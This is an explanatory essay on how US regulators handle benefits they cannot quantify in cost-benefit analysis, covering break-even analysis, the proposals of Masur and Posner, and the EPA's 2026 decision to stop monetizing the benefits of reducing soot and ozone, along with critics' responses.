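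These counts don't show how large the missing values are. In 44 of the 48 partly quantified rules, the known benefits already exceeded the known costs, so additional benefits would not have changed the decision to regulate, though they might have justified a stricter rule. Masur and Posner suspect that the missing values lead to too little regulation in some cases and too much in others.

They recommend that agencies publish a best estimate of every effect, even if it is largely a guess, and state how confident they are in it. Agencies should also plan how to test the estimate after the rule takes effect, and revise it as evidence arrives. In their example, a safety official suspects that a new chemical is harmful, based on experience and some tests on rats. She guesses that it will kill one in a hundred exposed workers and give half of those exposed ten headaches each. At $6 million per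 life and $20 per headache, masks for 100 workers would bring $6.01 million in benefits and cost $1 million. The benefit figure depends almost entirely on the guess about deaths, which is why the later tests matter.

Masur and Posner think calculating a break-even value is pointless. They argue that an agency that believes the rivers are worth more than $30 million must have some estimate in mind, and should publish it. The example of the stricter waste rule supports them, because the agency needs a value for u to choose between versions of the rule. If the agency is only deciding whether to issue a single rule, a break-even value may be enough, and it avoids giving a weak guess more authority than it deserves.

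The economist Robert Hahn would count unquantified effects as zero, partly to encourage agencies to measure them and partly because he considers any other number arbitrary. In a study of 136 rules, he assigned zero benefits to dozens, including one that required double hulls on oil tankers. The legal scholar Richard Parker objected that such rules clearly have some benefit. Masur and Posner agree with Parker and add that an incentive to measure is useless if measurement is impossible or too expensive. Hahn's incentive is also less direct than a zero in a hospital's score, because if a useful rule fails due to a zero, most of the loss falls on the people it would have protected, and the agency may lose little.

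A serious objection to published guesses is that an agency could choose them to justify a decision it has already made. Masur and Posner answer that later tests, and comparisons between agencies that price the same effect, would expose bias, but this works only if someone carries out the tests. Farber (2022), in *Unquantified Benefits*, points out that more complex analysis takes staff time and delays rules, and the delay is harmful when a rule would do a lot of good.

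### The case against a price

Some critics would reject a dollar value for certain effects even if the agency had perfect data. Sunstein distinguishes two forms of this objection. One is that willingness to pay is the wrong measure. Prisoners have little money, so the amount they would pay to avoid rape is a weak indication of how much they would suffer. Similarly, if people in wheelchairs would pay $200 a year for access to public toilets, it doesn't follow that access is worth only $200 to them, or that their right to it depends on that amount.

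The other objection is that a single scale hides differences in kind between dignity, health and natural beauty. Some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, may rule out an action whatever its benefits. Sunstein accepts that human goods differ in kind, but replies that a government that spends $5 million on one of them and refuses to spend $20 million has made a trade-off, whether or not it names a price.

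This reply is convincing for most spending decisions, but it doesn't require the agency to include every value in the sum. An evaluator can treat a right as a condition that every option must meet, then compare the remaining options by net benefit. Masur and Posner suggest a related approach for dignity and fairness. If an agency cannot price these values, it should publish the net benefit of everything it can price. If the rule fails on that measure, the agency should say so and explain why it is issuing the rule anyway.

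They want that explanation to be specific. The Department of Labor cited fairness in support of a rule to help veterans find jobs, although veterans had lower unemployment and higher median incomes than other people. The rule might still have helped poor veterans, but the department didn't show that it would.

### Who pays for valuation studies

An agency's interest in a valuation study depends on how reviewers treat unquantified benefits. Suppose an agency thinks the cleaner rivers from a proposed rule could be worth anything from 0 to $100 million, with all values equally likely. It would have to publish a study's result, and the rule would fail if the study valued the rivers below $30 million. If reviewers accept a general reference to unquantified benefits, the rule passes without a study but has a 30 per cent chance of failing with one. If reviewers count the rivers as zero, the rule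 fails without a study but has a 70 per cent chance of passing with one. An agency that wants the rule therefore has reason to pay for a study only if reviewers count unquantified benefits as zero.

The factories have the opposite interest. When reviewers accept unquantified benefits, a study gives the factories a 30 per cent chance of avoiding $90 million a year in costs. When reviewers count the rivers as zero, the factories already avoid those costs and would prefer no study. People who live near the rivers would then gain from one, but each has too little at stake to pay for it, so an organisation or public body would need to do it.

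Masur and Posner's data are consistent with this. Agencies left out all benefits in 47 of the 106 rules, but all costs in only 20. Companies supply cost figures because they want agencies to count them, though equipment also has a market price and clean air does not. Agencies may prefer not to quantify benefits because opponents can challenge a published figure in court. Sometimes the missing data seem easy to obtain. The Department of Homeland Security said it couldn't estimate how long certain visa applicants waited abroad for its own decisions, a claim Masur and Posner find implausible.

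Agencies can reuse a good valuation in many later rules, so no single rule has to justify the full cost of producing it. This is an argument for public funding, and Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, finds that federal money has played a significant role in such research. He welcomes break-even analysis as long as it doesn't divert attention and resources from measurement.

### Circular A-4 and the EPA's decision in 2026

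The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives agencies guidance on analysing rules in Circular A-4. It issued a new version in 2023 but withdrew it in early 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* describes. Under that text, agencies should put a monetary value on effects where they can and include important side effects as well as intended ones. If effects without a monetary value are likely to matter, the agency should do a break-even analysis and explain which are most important and why. OMB also warns that the option with the largest quantified net benefit is not always the best.

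The White House can waive these requirements, and courts don't enforce the presidential orders that impose them. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* reports that an October 2025 OMB memo dropped the analysis requirement for repealing rules that agencies consider plainly unlawful.

On 12 January 2026, the EPA published an economic analysis with a final rule on gas turbines in power plants. In a passage that Newsday quotes, the agency said it was "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone" (PM2.5 is fine particles, or soot). The EPA would continue to quantify emissions until it was confident enough in its models to price the effects. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) cites an internal email that extends the change to all proposals from the agency's air office.

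The EPA's main reason is that earlier estimates gave the public a false sense of precision, especially as pollution fell and the remaining effects became less certain. It objects to single figures where it thinks a range would be more honest, and questions whether cleaner air brings measurable benefits where pollution is already below the national limits. It also notes that soot and ozone supplied most of the benefits of many rules aimed at other pollutants. In *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (Axios, 2026), an agency spokesperson says that not monetizing an effect "DOES NOT equal not considering" it. The agency may still consider the effect in its deliberations, but the effect counts as zero in the net benefit. Readers also can't tell from tonnes of emissions how many people will fall ill.

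Critics told Michigan Public (2026) that the change could make it easier to roll back regulations. When an agency weakens a rule, the lost health benefits are a cost of the decision, and leaving them out of the analysis makes the weaker rule look better.

The most detailed rebuttal, Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, relies largely on the EPA's own documents. The agency's guidelines recommend a best estimate and a range, and its earlier analyses included ranges and tests of different assumptions. When the EPA tightened the soot limit in 2024, it said studies still showed a link between soot and deaths with no safe threshold, although it acknowledged more uncertainty at low concentrations. It also estimated that the new limit would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032. The economists who wrote the rebuttal have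 spent decades on such valuations and have a stake in their use, but anyone can check the quotations.

Their strongest point is that if uncertainty is a reason to remove benefits from the sum, it is also a reason to remove costs. The turbine analysis gives compliance costs in dollars, even though it spends only six lines on the uncertainty in those costs and concedes that they may be too high. Leaving the benefits out also counts them as zero, which is no more cautious than using an estimate. *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*, a reposted news article, reports that a 2024 analysis for turbines had put these benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year, a range that doesn't include zero.

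An agency that distrusts its health models could still publish a break-even value. If weakening a rule saves companies $100 million a year and a statistical life is valued at $9 million, about 11 additional deaths a year would cancel out the savings, even if the change did no other harm. This calculation requires a value per life but no model of how many people soot kills, and readers could compare the result with the EPA's earlier estimates.
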